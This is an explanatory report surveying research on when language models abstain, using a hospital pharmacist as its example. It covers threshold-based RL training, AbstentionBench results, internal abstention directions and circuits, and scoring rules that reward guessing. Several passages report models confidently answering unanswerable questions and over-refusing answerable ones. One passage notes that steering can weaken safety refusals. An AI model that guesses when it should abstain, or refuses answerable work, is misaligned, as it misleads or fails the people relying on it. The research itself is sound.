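If prompting fails, a developer can train a model on stated thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each maths problem, a program drew a threshold t at random and put it in the prompt. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t). The training failed. The model abstained about as often whatever t was, and it abstained too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer lost no points.

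The researchers then trained the model to report a confidence p instead, with a reward that covers every threshold at once. Suppose software gives the answer whenever p is above the user's threshold t. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one −1, and a withheld one 2t − 1. Answering then pays exactly when the chance of being right is above t. Now average over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

- Software gives the answer at every threshold below p. This contributes p if the answer is right and −p if it is wrong.
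- Software withholds it at every threshold above p. The average of 2t − 1 over that range contributes p − p².

The sum is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. This is the reward for accurate confidence from the previous section, so a model that learned it perfectly would suit any threshold a user picks.

This worked well in mathematics. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the trained model solved only 39.5%, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5. But its confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had higher confidence 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.

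The results outside mathematics are more mixed than the paper suggests. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, the same measure rose from 56% before the training to 70% after it, although the training used only maths problems. The paper calls this a transferable skill. But the model had the right answer to only 5.8% of the questions, and its confidence was still far too high. At a threshold of 50%, it either gave a wrong answer or withheld a right one on 46% of the questions, so at most 11% of the answers it gave were right, when the user had asked for 50%. For BeyondAIME, the same calculation shows that at least 64% of the answers given were right.

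### How training lost the threshold

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why the training on stated thresholds failed and proposes a corrected method called RLEC. It traces the failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm. In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, eight in this case, and each response gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training makes the corresponding response more or less likely.

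Suppose 2 of the 8 responses are right and 6 are wrong. Each cell gives the value for a right response, then for a wrong one.

| Threshold | Reward | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| 90% | 1 and −9 | 7.5 and −2.5 | 1.73 and −0.58 |

The penalty for a wrong answer is nine times as large at the higher threshold, but the division removes the difference. The same happens at any other threshold, and in a group with 2 abstentions and 6 wrong answers. The model can learn from such groups that a right answer gets a higher reward than abstaining, and abstaining a higher reward than a wrong answer, but not how much higher. A group in which all responses get the same reward has no effect.

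The threshold affects training only in groups that contain all three outcomes. In a group with 2 right answers, 2 abstentions and 4 wrong answers, a third of the attempts are right, so training encourages abstaining if the threshold is above one third and discourages it if the threshold is lower, as it should. But such groups were rare in the runs He and colleagues examined, and became rarer as training went on.

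The same flaw probably explains why most changes to the reward for abstaining had little effect on models trained with TruthRL. Once abstaining gets a higher reward than a wrong answer, GRPO mostly discards the size of the difference.

RLEC's first fix is to skip the division and train directly on the values left after subtracting the average (1.5 and −0.5 at one threshold, 7.5 and −2.5 at the other). Without the division, however, a few wrong answers at a threshold of 99%, which lose 99 points each, can overwhelm everything else the model is learning.

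The second repair multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)^b. This factor is the same for every reward at a given threshold, so answering still has a positive expected reward exactly when the chance of being right is above t. Setting b = 0 leaves the rewards unchanged. With b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. At a threshold of 90%, that is a gain of 0.1 instead of 1, or a loss of 0.9 instead of 9. When He and colleagues kept b at 0 throughout training, the model learned to distinguish thresholds, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. When they kept b at 1, it never learned to distinguish them. RLEC therefore raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training.

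An independent experiment fits this account. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on stated thresholds without the division, but with the same rewards as b = 1. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the share of questions answered by only 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 points in a control model whose reward ignored the stated threshold. Terven and colleagues note that if every response in a group is an attempted answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the average cancels the change. Their training was also much shorter, with 504 questions against RLEC's 30,000, so the reward may not be the only cause.

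### Requested and achieved accuracy

He and colleagues trained RLEC on maths problems and on questions about supplied paragraphs, with thresholds of up to 90%, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which their 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with TruthRL or with the earlier method for stated thresholds hardly changed.

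This is progress, because Mohamadi and colleagues had needed a separate model for each penalty. When they trained one model to use the penalty given in the prompt, it responded only weakly. With separate models, raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers on competition maths from 11.4% to 2.75% of all questions, while abstention rose to 34%.

Still, 81% accuracy is well short of the 90% the user requested. The true shortfall is more than nine points, because a model that gave only answers with at least a 90% chance of being right would average above 90%.

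A larger model came much closer to the requested accuracy on average, but its results varied widely between benchmarks. Across thresholds from 0 to 90%, the 30-billion-parameter version fell short by a mean of 0.1 points with all the questions pooled, but by 8.3 points with each benchmark weighted equally. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, the mean shortfall was 36.8 points. The model got 8.3% of these questions right when it had to answer all of them, and staying at that accuracy for every threshold would have produced a mean shortfall of 37.5 points. Raising the threshold therefore seems to have barely improved its accuracy. On easy questions, a model can meet the threshold without learning to abstain. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only to be right scored 93% on school maths, so it met every threshold up to 90% this way.

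He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, which uses the reward derived above to train a model to report its confidence; software then applies the threshold. At the same coverage, the larger models trained with each method made about the same number of errors. On a combined score for right and wrong answers, RLEC did better with the larger model (0.261 versus 0.236) but worse with the smaller one (0.214 versus 0.235).

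The smaller RLEC model falls short of the requested accuracy by 1.3 points on average, against 9.0 for the small RLCR model, but most of that difference is probably an artefact of the measure. The small RLCR model apparently almost never reported a confidence of 90% or more, so it answered almost nothing at that threshold. If a model answers nothing, the measure counts its accuracy as zero, although a hospital would not consider that a failure to meet the requested accuracy. Counting it as zero adds a shortfall of 90 points at one of the ten thresholds, or 9 points on average.

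RLEC has a clearer advantage in how finely users can set the threshold. The RLCR model reported confidence only in steps of 10 points, while RLEC responded to one-point changes in the threshold on competition maths problems.

Training of this kind may also depend on the exact prompt. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on examples with four different thresholds. As intended, the model then answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words.", which a pharmacist in a hurry might easily type, the model went back to answering 93% of the questions. RLEC used a different training method, and the published tests kept the wording used in training, so they don't show whether it has the same weakness.

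### What a product could use now

For now, a product should apply the threshold in software, so that raising it can only remove answers. The system can also store each answer with its confidence and show or hide it as the user changes the threshold. If the model is given the threshold instead, it has to write a new answer each time, which may differ from the last one.

This design needs a good confidence score, and RiskEval showed that the confidence percentages models state are often much too high. Two of the studies recalibrated P(True), the model's own estimate that its answer is true, against graded answers. Terven and colleagues also trained a separate selector, a copy of the model that learned from 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer is right. The first three rows of the table are averages over Moon's 12 small models, and the rest are for Qwen3-14B.

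| Confidence score | Threshold | Questions answered | Right among those answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalibrated P(True), small models | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| Recalibrated P(True), small models | 75% | 17% | 82% |
| Recalibrated P(True), small models | 90% | 4% | 89% |
| Recalibrated P(True), Qwen3-14B | 65% | 40% | 77% |
| Recalibrated P(True), Qwen3-14B | 85% | 0.1% | 100% (two answers) |
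| Trained selector, Qwen3-14B | 65% | 41% | 84% |
| Trained selector, Qwen3-14B | 85% | 21% | 89% |

Accuracy reached the requested level or came within about a point of it, but the systems answered few questions at strict settings. The selector helped most at those settings. At a requested accuracy of 85%, the system answered about 420 of 2,000 trivia questions with the selector and two with recalibrated P(True). Training three selectors took under two hours on a single machine, so a better score need not take much computing time. Both studies graded questions from the same collections they tested on, and a hospital would also have to grade a sample of its own questions.

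Google and Amazon already sell grounding checks with thresholds that work this way, but the operator sets the threshold, and the score measures how well the documents support an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. To let pharmacists set a threshold for correctness, a hospital would need a score that measures correctness and a control on the screen.

The hospital should label the positions on the threshold control with measured results instead of requested confidence. None of these systems reliably delivers what a label like "90% confident" implies, but the hospital can test and update a label like "2 wrong answers in 100, half of all questions answered". It could also set a minimum strictness for questions about doses and let pharmacists choose a stricter setting but not a more lenient one.

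## Whether abstention carries over to new kinds of question

A label such as "2 wrong answers in 100" holds only for questions like the ones the hospital graded. Kamath, Jia and Liang described this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar ones, so its own probabilities did not reliably show when it should abstain. Using those probabilities, the system could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. Using a separate program that predicted the model's errors, it could answer 56% at the same accuracy. Training that program on some unfamiliar questions helped, even if they came from a different source than the test questions.

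In that test, the right decision depended on whether the model could answer. Some questions call for abstention however good the model is.

### Five reasons to abstain

| Reason | Example | Useful reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model does not know | The maximum dose of a drug that its training data barely mentioned | "I don't know" |
| Nobody knows | The maximum dose for a group of patients that nobody has studied | There is no established maximum |
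| The question is underspecified | The maximum dose for a child, with no weight given | A request for the weight |
| The question has a false premise | How much to raise the dose in kidney impairment, when the rule is to halve it | A correction |
| The facts have changed | The adult maximum, which the manufacturer has cut since the model's training | A warning that the figure may be out of date |

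Operators usually set a confidence threshold using questions that have right answers. The threshold works for questions about a drug the model barely knows, because the model's answers will tend to vary. A question nobody can answer may also produce varied answers, unless the training text repeats a popular guess.

But if the model silently assumes that the child weighs 20 kg, ten samples may agree on a dose that is right for a 20 kg child. If the pharmacist asks how much to raise a dose that she should halve, the samples may agree on an increase. A model can also be justifiably confident in a maximum dose that was correct when its training ended but is now out of date. In these cases the pharmacist also needs a more specific reply than "I don't know", so that she knows to supply the weight, drop the assumption that the dose should rise, or look for a newer document.

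### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. It distinguishes six reasons to abstain: answers nobody knows, false premises, outdated facts, missing context, unclear intent, and questions that depend on personal opinion. The six do not include cases where the answer is known but the model doesn't know it, which confidence thresholds handle best.

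The main measure is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. The other measures are precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and accuracy on the answerable questions. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed doubt, asked for a missing detail or corrected the premise, even if it also gave a partial answer. A small language model classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

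Abstention recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but close to zero on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. A pharmacist who forgets to mention a patient's kidney impairment asks a similarly incomplete question.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama 3.1's average recall was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. More accurate models abstained more often on incomplete maths problems but less often on questions whose answers had changed.

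Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Training on example replies and human preferences raised recall for most reasons to abstain but lowered it for missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few questions with missing context.

### The loss after reasoning training

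Kirichenko and colleagues tested how reasoning training affects abstention by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

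The reported average loss is 24%, which appears to mean percentage points, the average of 20 and 28. The models lost about a third of their original recall. The loss extended to maths and science, the subjects in which reasoning training helps most. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, while its recall stayed flat or fell. Doubt often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

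Two pairs of models are too few to establish a typical loss, and other comparisons show smaller losses. The last stage of Tülu's training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, lowered average recall by only 1 or 2 points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base. R1 declined fewer unanswerable questions on all three tests, by 6, 22 and 8 points. Reasoning training seems to reduce abstention, but the size of the reduction probably depends on the training method and the questions.

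Operators can recover some of the loss with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every question. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that described situations in which the model should abstain. It raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision, but the researchers doubt that it improves a model's underlying ability to reason about uncertainty. Because the prompt listed the reasons to abstain, the result is weak evidence about how models handle reasons that an operator forgets to list.

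### Results for newer models

*TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, gives results for two commercial models from late 2025 on six of the same collections. The table shows abstention recall.

| Reason to abstain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody knows the answer | 100% | 96% |
| Missing context, in questions about social stereotypes | 100% | 84% |
| No agreed answer | 86% | 93% |
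| Facts have changed | 73% | 36% |
| Missing context, in maths problems | 62% | 68% |
| False premise | 56% | 59% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of only about 14 to 56 questions each, so the ranking of the two models means little. The differences between kinds of question are harder to dismiss. Claude's recall for missing context was 38 percentage points lower on maths questions than on questions about stereotypes, although the reason to abstain was the same in both. This may be because developers trained their models on many questions about stereotypes.

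The low figures for changed facts may be misleading. Kirichenko and colleagues labelled answers that changed between October and December 2024. A model released about a year later may have learned the new answer, in which case it should give that answer instead of abstaining. The same doubt applies to Gemini 3's recall of 20%, which is listed in *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA*, a Wizwand page that collects benchmark results.

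Frontier models usually abstain when they should on SQuAD 2.0, a familiar reading test from 2018 in which some passages lack the answer. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports that these models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the test's unanswerable questions, while open models without extra training answered 29% to 51%.

A less familiar test gave worse results. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight recent models answered multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, first with the right option present and then with a wrong one in its place. With the right option present, abstention rates varied widely. ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of the time, and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. No model abstained much more when the right option was replaced. Abstention rose by an average of only 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models,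 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

Models can also mistake one reason to abstain for another. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on facts published after their training had ended. The models denied the question's premise in 32.4% of replies without retrieval and in 13.8% with a single search. If a pharmacist asked why the manufacturer had cut a drug's maximum dose, such a model might reply that it hadn't. This is worse than "I don't know", because she might believe it and use the old maximum.

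### Reasoning models that detect a problem and answer anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied why reasoning models fail to abstain in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five open models maths problems that lacked a necessary fact or had some other flaw, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable test problems. In some failures the model invented the missing fact, such as a handling charge. In others it kept returning to the same point until it reached the 10,000-token limit, sometimes after noting that information was missing.

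The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model answer at once. In more than half of the cases that had run to the limit, the model replied "I don't know" at one or more of these points. This is weak evidence that the model had detected the flaw, because a long chain of reasoning gives many chances for a stray "I don't know". Probes of the model's internal activations provide better evidence. By the end of the reasoning, the probes for most models distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy. They might be detecting something that merely accompanies unsolvable problems, such as hesitant reasoning, but that would still be a usable warning.

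Their remedy runs the probe throughout the reasoning. When the estimated chance that the problem is unsolvable passes a threshold, a program inserts an instruction to make no assumptions, and to stop and reply "I don't know" if anything is missing. The program can also end the reasoning early.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems, before and after | Right on solvable problems, before and after |
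| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

Both the inserted instruction and the early exit contributed to the remedy's effect. For the Llama model, abstention reached only 26% without the instruction and 43% without the early exit. On a second collection, of easier word problems, the full remedy raised abstention by 7 to 30 points. Liu and colleagues tested the remedy only on maths, so a hospital would have to train and test a probe on its own questions.

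### What Abstain-R1 learned

Liang and colleagues tried to train the model itself to abstain. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,600 written examples from parts of Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark. They then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unsolvable. On a solvable problem, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. On an unsolvable problem, "I don't know" scored 0.3 points, and a correct explanation of what was missing added another 0.7.

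These rewards teach something different from a confidence threshold. Let q be the chance that a problem is unsolvable, and p the chance that the model gets it right if it is solvable. Leaving out the reward for correct formatting, which either reply can earn, answering earns (1 − q)p on average. Abstaining with a correct explanation earns q − (1 − q). Abstaining is therefore better only if

q > (1 + p)/(2 + p).

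Even a model with no chance of solving the problem (p = 0) should answer unless the problem is more likely than not to be unsolvable. The rewards therefore encourage the model to detect flawed problems, but not to admit ignorance.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on questions from the sources used in training and on two benchmarks that were new to it.

| Test | Unanswerable questions declined, before and after | Answerable questions declined, before and after |
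| --- | --- | --- |
| Same sources as the training data | 9.4% → 68.1% | 18.8% → 20.4% |
| Abstain-QA (new) | 30.0% → 40.1% | 15.3% → 16.8% |
| SelfAware (new) | 82.3% → 91.4% | Not reported |

The gain shrank from 58.7 points on familiar sources to 10.1 and 9.1 on the new ones. This comparison slightly understates how well the training carried over, because on SelfAware the model had only 17.7 points left to gain and gained about half of them. On Abstain-QA it gained only a seventh of what was possible. The 58.7 points also exaggerate what the model learned, since putting five examples in the prompt raised the original model from 9.4% to 59.2%, though it then declined 23.2% of the answerable questions.

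Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserved performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But a version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% and declined only 0.5% of the answerable ones. By that comparison, learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points and made the model decline one answerable question in five. The model would have got some of these wrong, so not all were false refusals. The penalty for declining solvable problems limited how many answerable questions the model declined. Without it, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones.

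Other attempts to carry abstention across subjects have had mixed results. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention learned from example replies did not generalise well. But *You Only Pass Once* (2026) suggests that model size may matter. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to abstain on one test of common sense detected only 8% of the unanswerable questions in another. A second probe in the same model, trained on questions that combine several facts, abstained on 70% and 91% of the answerable questions in two other tests. Both failures disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter model, where the common-sense probe detected 85% of the unanswerable questions.

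### Abstention directions

If abstention were a single skill, a model's internal activity should look similar whatever the reason for abstaining. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons: ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. For each reason they built pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant phrase. A question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out is ambiguous, for example, while one about the 2006 film is not. They averaged the model's activations over 64 questions of each type and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction r. They then changed the model's internal state h to

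h′ = h + mr.

In the middle layers, a positive m generally made the model abstain more, and a negative m made it abstain less.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen3-4B, the main model tested, it was 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.19 between missing knowledge and harmful requests, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harmful requests. These overlaps are small but larger than expected by chance, since a random direction would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Even at 0.19, less than 4% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

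Steering the model along one direction still affected other kinds of abstention, though unevenly. The ambiguity direction changed abstention for missing knowledge but not for harmful requests. The other two directions each affected all three kinds. When the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model invented an actress for a film role it had previously said it could not recall. They warn that, conversely, reducing excessive abstention might weaken a model's safety refusals.

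The missing-knowledge questions were about invented people and works, such as the author of a novel that doesn't exist, so they resemble questions with a false premise more than questions about a real drug whose dose the model never learned. Itai and colleagues tested the directions only on questions built in the same way, in two small models, and left new kinds of data to future work. They describe another 2026 study, by Son and colleagues, which found that refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant component, so the size of the overlap remains unsettled.

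### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and abstaining. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the model writes its first token, they computed

Δ = (highest score of any token that starts an answer) − (highest score of any token that starts an abstention).

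If Δ is positive, the model favours answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ tended to be lower on unanswerable questions, but was still positive 27% of the time.

The researchers then searched for the components that affect Δ most, and found a small set in every model (a median of 5.2% of all components). Components that promote answering act mostly in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. This might explain why a model can contain signs that a question is unanswerable and still answer it.

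Moderately strengthening the abstention components cut the share of unanswerable questions the model answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The model became more cautious overall but not much better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

A small neural network that takes each component's contribution as a separate input did better, raising the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cutting abstention on answerable questions to 12.7%. Without further training, it also improved decisions for all 12 models tested, including two larger ones, on both new question collections. The average share of correct decisions across models rose from 87% to 92% on HotpotQA and from 67% to 76% on SelfAware.

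This is some of the best evidence for transfer, but the new collections resembled the training collections. HotpotQA, like one of the training collections, consists of questions that combine several facts. SelfAware is so similar to another, KUQ, that Kirichenko and colleagues expected similar results from both. The network had therefore seen similar reasons to abstain, though not the same questions.

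The two studies have different implications for training. If the directions for different reasons overlap only slightly, learning to abstain for one reason should help only a little with the others. If a common early push towards answering prevents abstention, weakening it should increase abstention for every reason, along with false refusals. Neither study ran a direct test, which would be to train a model on all but one reason, say false premises, and then test it on that one. Nguyen and colleagues also leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, so their circuit may not explain what happens when a model doesn't know the answer.

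### One skill or several habits

A model seems to have a general readiness to abstain, which prompts, training and internal steering can raise or lower across several reasons for abstaining at once. Recognising when to abstain seems to depend much more on the kind of question. One model caught every question about stereotypes that lacked context but only 62% of such questions in maths, and Tülu's training improved abstention for most reasons but worsened it for missing context. A single general skill would not easily explain these differences.

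Still, some of the ability to recognise when to abstain carries over to new kinds of question. On Abstain-QA, Abstain-R1's training widened the gap between the share of unanswerable questions the model declined and the share of answerable ones from 14.7 to 23.3 points, which greater caution alone would not easily explain. The model that learned to report its confidence on maths problems also became better at ranking its answers to factual questions by how likely they were to be correct, though it remained far too confident. The most likely explanation is that models have a shared tendency to abstain and separate abilities to detect each kind of problem, with modest transfer between those abilities. Larger models may transfer more, but the only evidence is one small experiment with probes.

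A stricter confidence threshold would therefore do little to protect the hospital from incomplete questions and outdated facts. It would withhold more good answers and might still let through a high-confidence dose for a child of unknown weight. The hospital could instead require the pharmacist to enter the patient's age, weight and kidney function before the model answers, and show the date of each source beside the dose. Ordinary software can enforce both rules without detecting that anything is missing from the question. False premises are harder to handle this way because a form can't list every mistaken assumption in advance.

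## How strict modes are tested and scored

Before the hospital adopts any of these rules, it needs to know whether they prevent more harm than they cause, which the usual scores can't measure. In the first section's example, a system that received 1,000 questions gave 760 right answers and 40 wrong ones at the lower threshold, and 490 right and 10 wrong at the higher one.

| Setting | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 20 |
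| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower threshold | 76% | 4% | 720 | −40 |
| Higher threshold | 49% | 1% | 480 | 290 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, makes the stricter setting look much worse because it counts a withheld answer as wrong. Ranking systems by their share of wrong answers favors one that refuses every question. A score that subtracts a penalty λ for each wrong answer avoids both problems, but someone has to choose λ. The stricter setting's higher threshold withholds 270 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones, so it scores better only if λ is above 9.

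Ranking real models by accuracy alone can hide how often they are wrong. In *KGHaluBench*, a 2026 benchmark of factual knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would tie on accuracy because each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. But Llama described 30.0% incorrectly and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined more often.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that such rankings help to keep wrong answers in language models. Their argument has four premises:

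1. Learning to predict text leaves a model producing some false statements, even if the text contains no errors.
2. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but under right-or-wrong scoring a guess is always the better bet.
3. Most influential benchmarks use right-or-wrong scoring.
4. Developers choose their data, methods and models by benchmark scores.

The premise about text prediction rests on a theorem that compares writing with sorting. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort them with the language model by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a fixed cut-off. Then

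error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false responses, and δ measures miscalibration at the cut-off, which ordinary training on text tends to keep small. For a person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is small too. No model can sort true birthdays from false ones if it has never seen them, so it must also make mistakes when it writes them. A related theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Both results describe a model before the later stages of training, which can reduce these errors.

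Abstaining scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of guessing a birthday at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations featured on four leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a 10-point scale. The grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, so even there an invented answer can score higher than an honest refusal. The testing company Artificial Analysis now classes three of the ten (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam) as legacy tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its account of its methods. But HLE-Diamond,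 which replaced Humanity's Last Exam in the company's main index, still counts only right answers.

The premise about developers' choices has the least direct support. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI publish these scores for their models, which shows that developers care about the scores but not how much the scores influence their decisions. One of the paper's examples suggests that this influence is limited. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. The older model has the higher accuracy, as the argument predicts, but OpenAI released the newer one anyway.

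Scores affect models more directly when they are used as rewards in training. *KARL* (2026), which presents a method for teaching models to abstain, reports that a right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts that leading benchmarks don't reward abstaining, but argues that reforming them changes training only where a benchmark is also used as training data, as the school maths collection GSM8K is. Kalai and colleagues would presumably answer that scores also influence which methods developers adopt. Rewarding abstention needs care, because in some of *KARL*'s comparison runs the model quickly learned to abstain on every question.

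### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose what they call an open rubric, in which the question states how the answer will be scored. With a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns t, and a wrong answer earns 0. If s is this score, then

s′ = (s − t)/(1 − t)

turns it into the earlier scale with an error penalty of λ = t/(1 − t). At t = 75%, the prompt could say either that abstaining earns 75% credit or that a wrong answer costs 3 points. At t = 0, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess.

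The researchers tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They added a simple consistency check to each model. The model answers twice, then judges whether its answers agree, and the system abstains if they don't. The table shows the results when the question didn't include a scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

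| Model | Right, without → with the check | Wrong, without → with the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check prevented between one third and two thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would reject it. A hospital would accept it even if the penalty for errors were quite low. Gemini lost 10 points of accuracy and avoided 19 points of errors, so the check improves its score if the penalty, λ, is above about 0.5. The break-even penalty is lower for the other three models.

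The researchers then stated the rule in the question. These are the average scores per question at λ = 1.

| Model | Rule not stated, without → with the check | Rule stated, without → with the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check raises every score in both columns, so the penalty alone makes the check worth using, whether or not the question mentions the penalty. Stating the penalty in the question also improved the models' scores without the check. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, close to its score with the check.

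Kalai and colleagues report that with stated rules the check helped at every penalty, including zero. At a penalty of zero, though, they changed what the check does. The model had been told never to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers, and accuracy rose by 1 or 2 points. That is a sensible use of the stated rule, but it doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing correct answers.

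Telling models to guess also showed that they knew more than their ordinary accuracy indicated. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 37% to 46% correct, and GPT-5-mini rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, which put it ahead of o4-mini.

All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at thresholds of 75% and 90%, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They responded to the threshold more than the models in RiskEval did, but a hospital still couldn't rely on them.

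### Objections to open rubrics

People rarely state a penalty when they ask a question. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are therefore more realistic, and that such tests could in principle measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. A model could do well under open rubrics and still be no more cautious about a child's medicine dose than about a trivia question when nobody mentions the stakes. This matters less for operators, who can put the penalty in the system prompt.

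Dividing replies into right, wrong and abstained is also crude. A reply such as "I would guess 2,000 mg, but check the renal guidance" fits none of the three, yet it may be the best one for a pharmacist. Kalai and colleagues agree that future tests should handle hedged answers.

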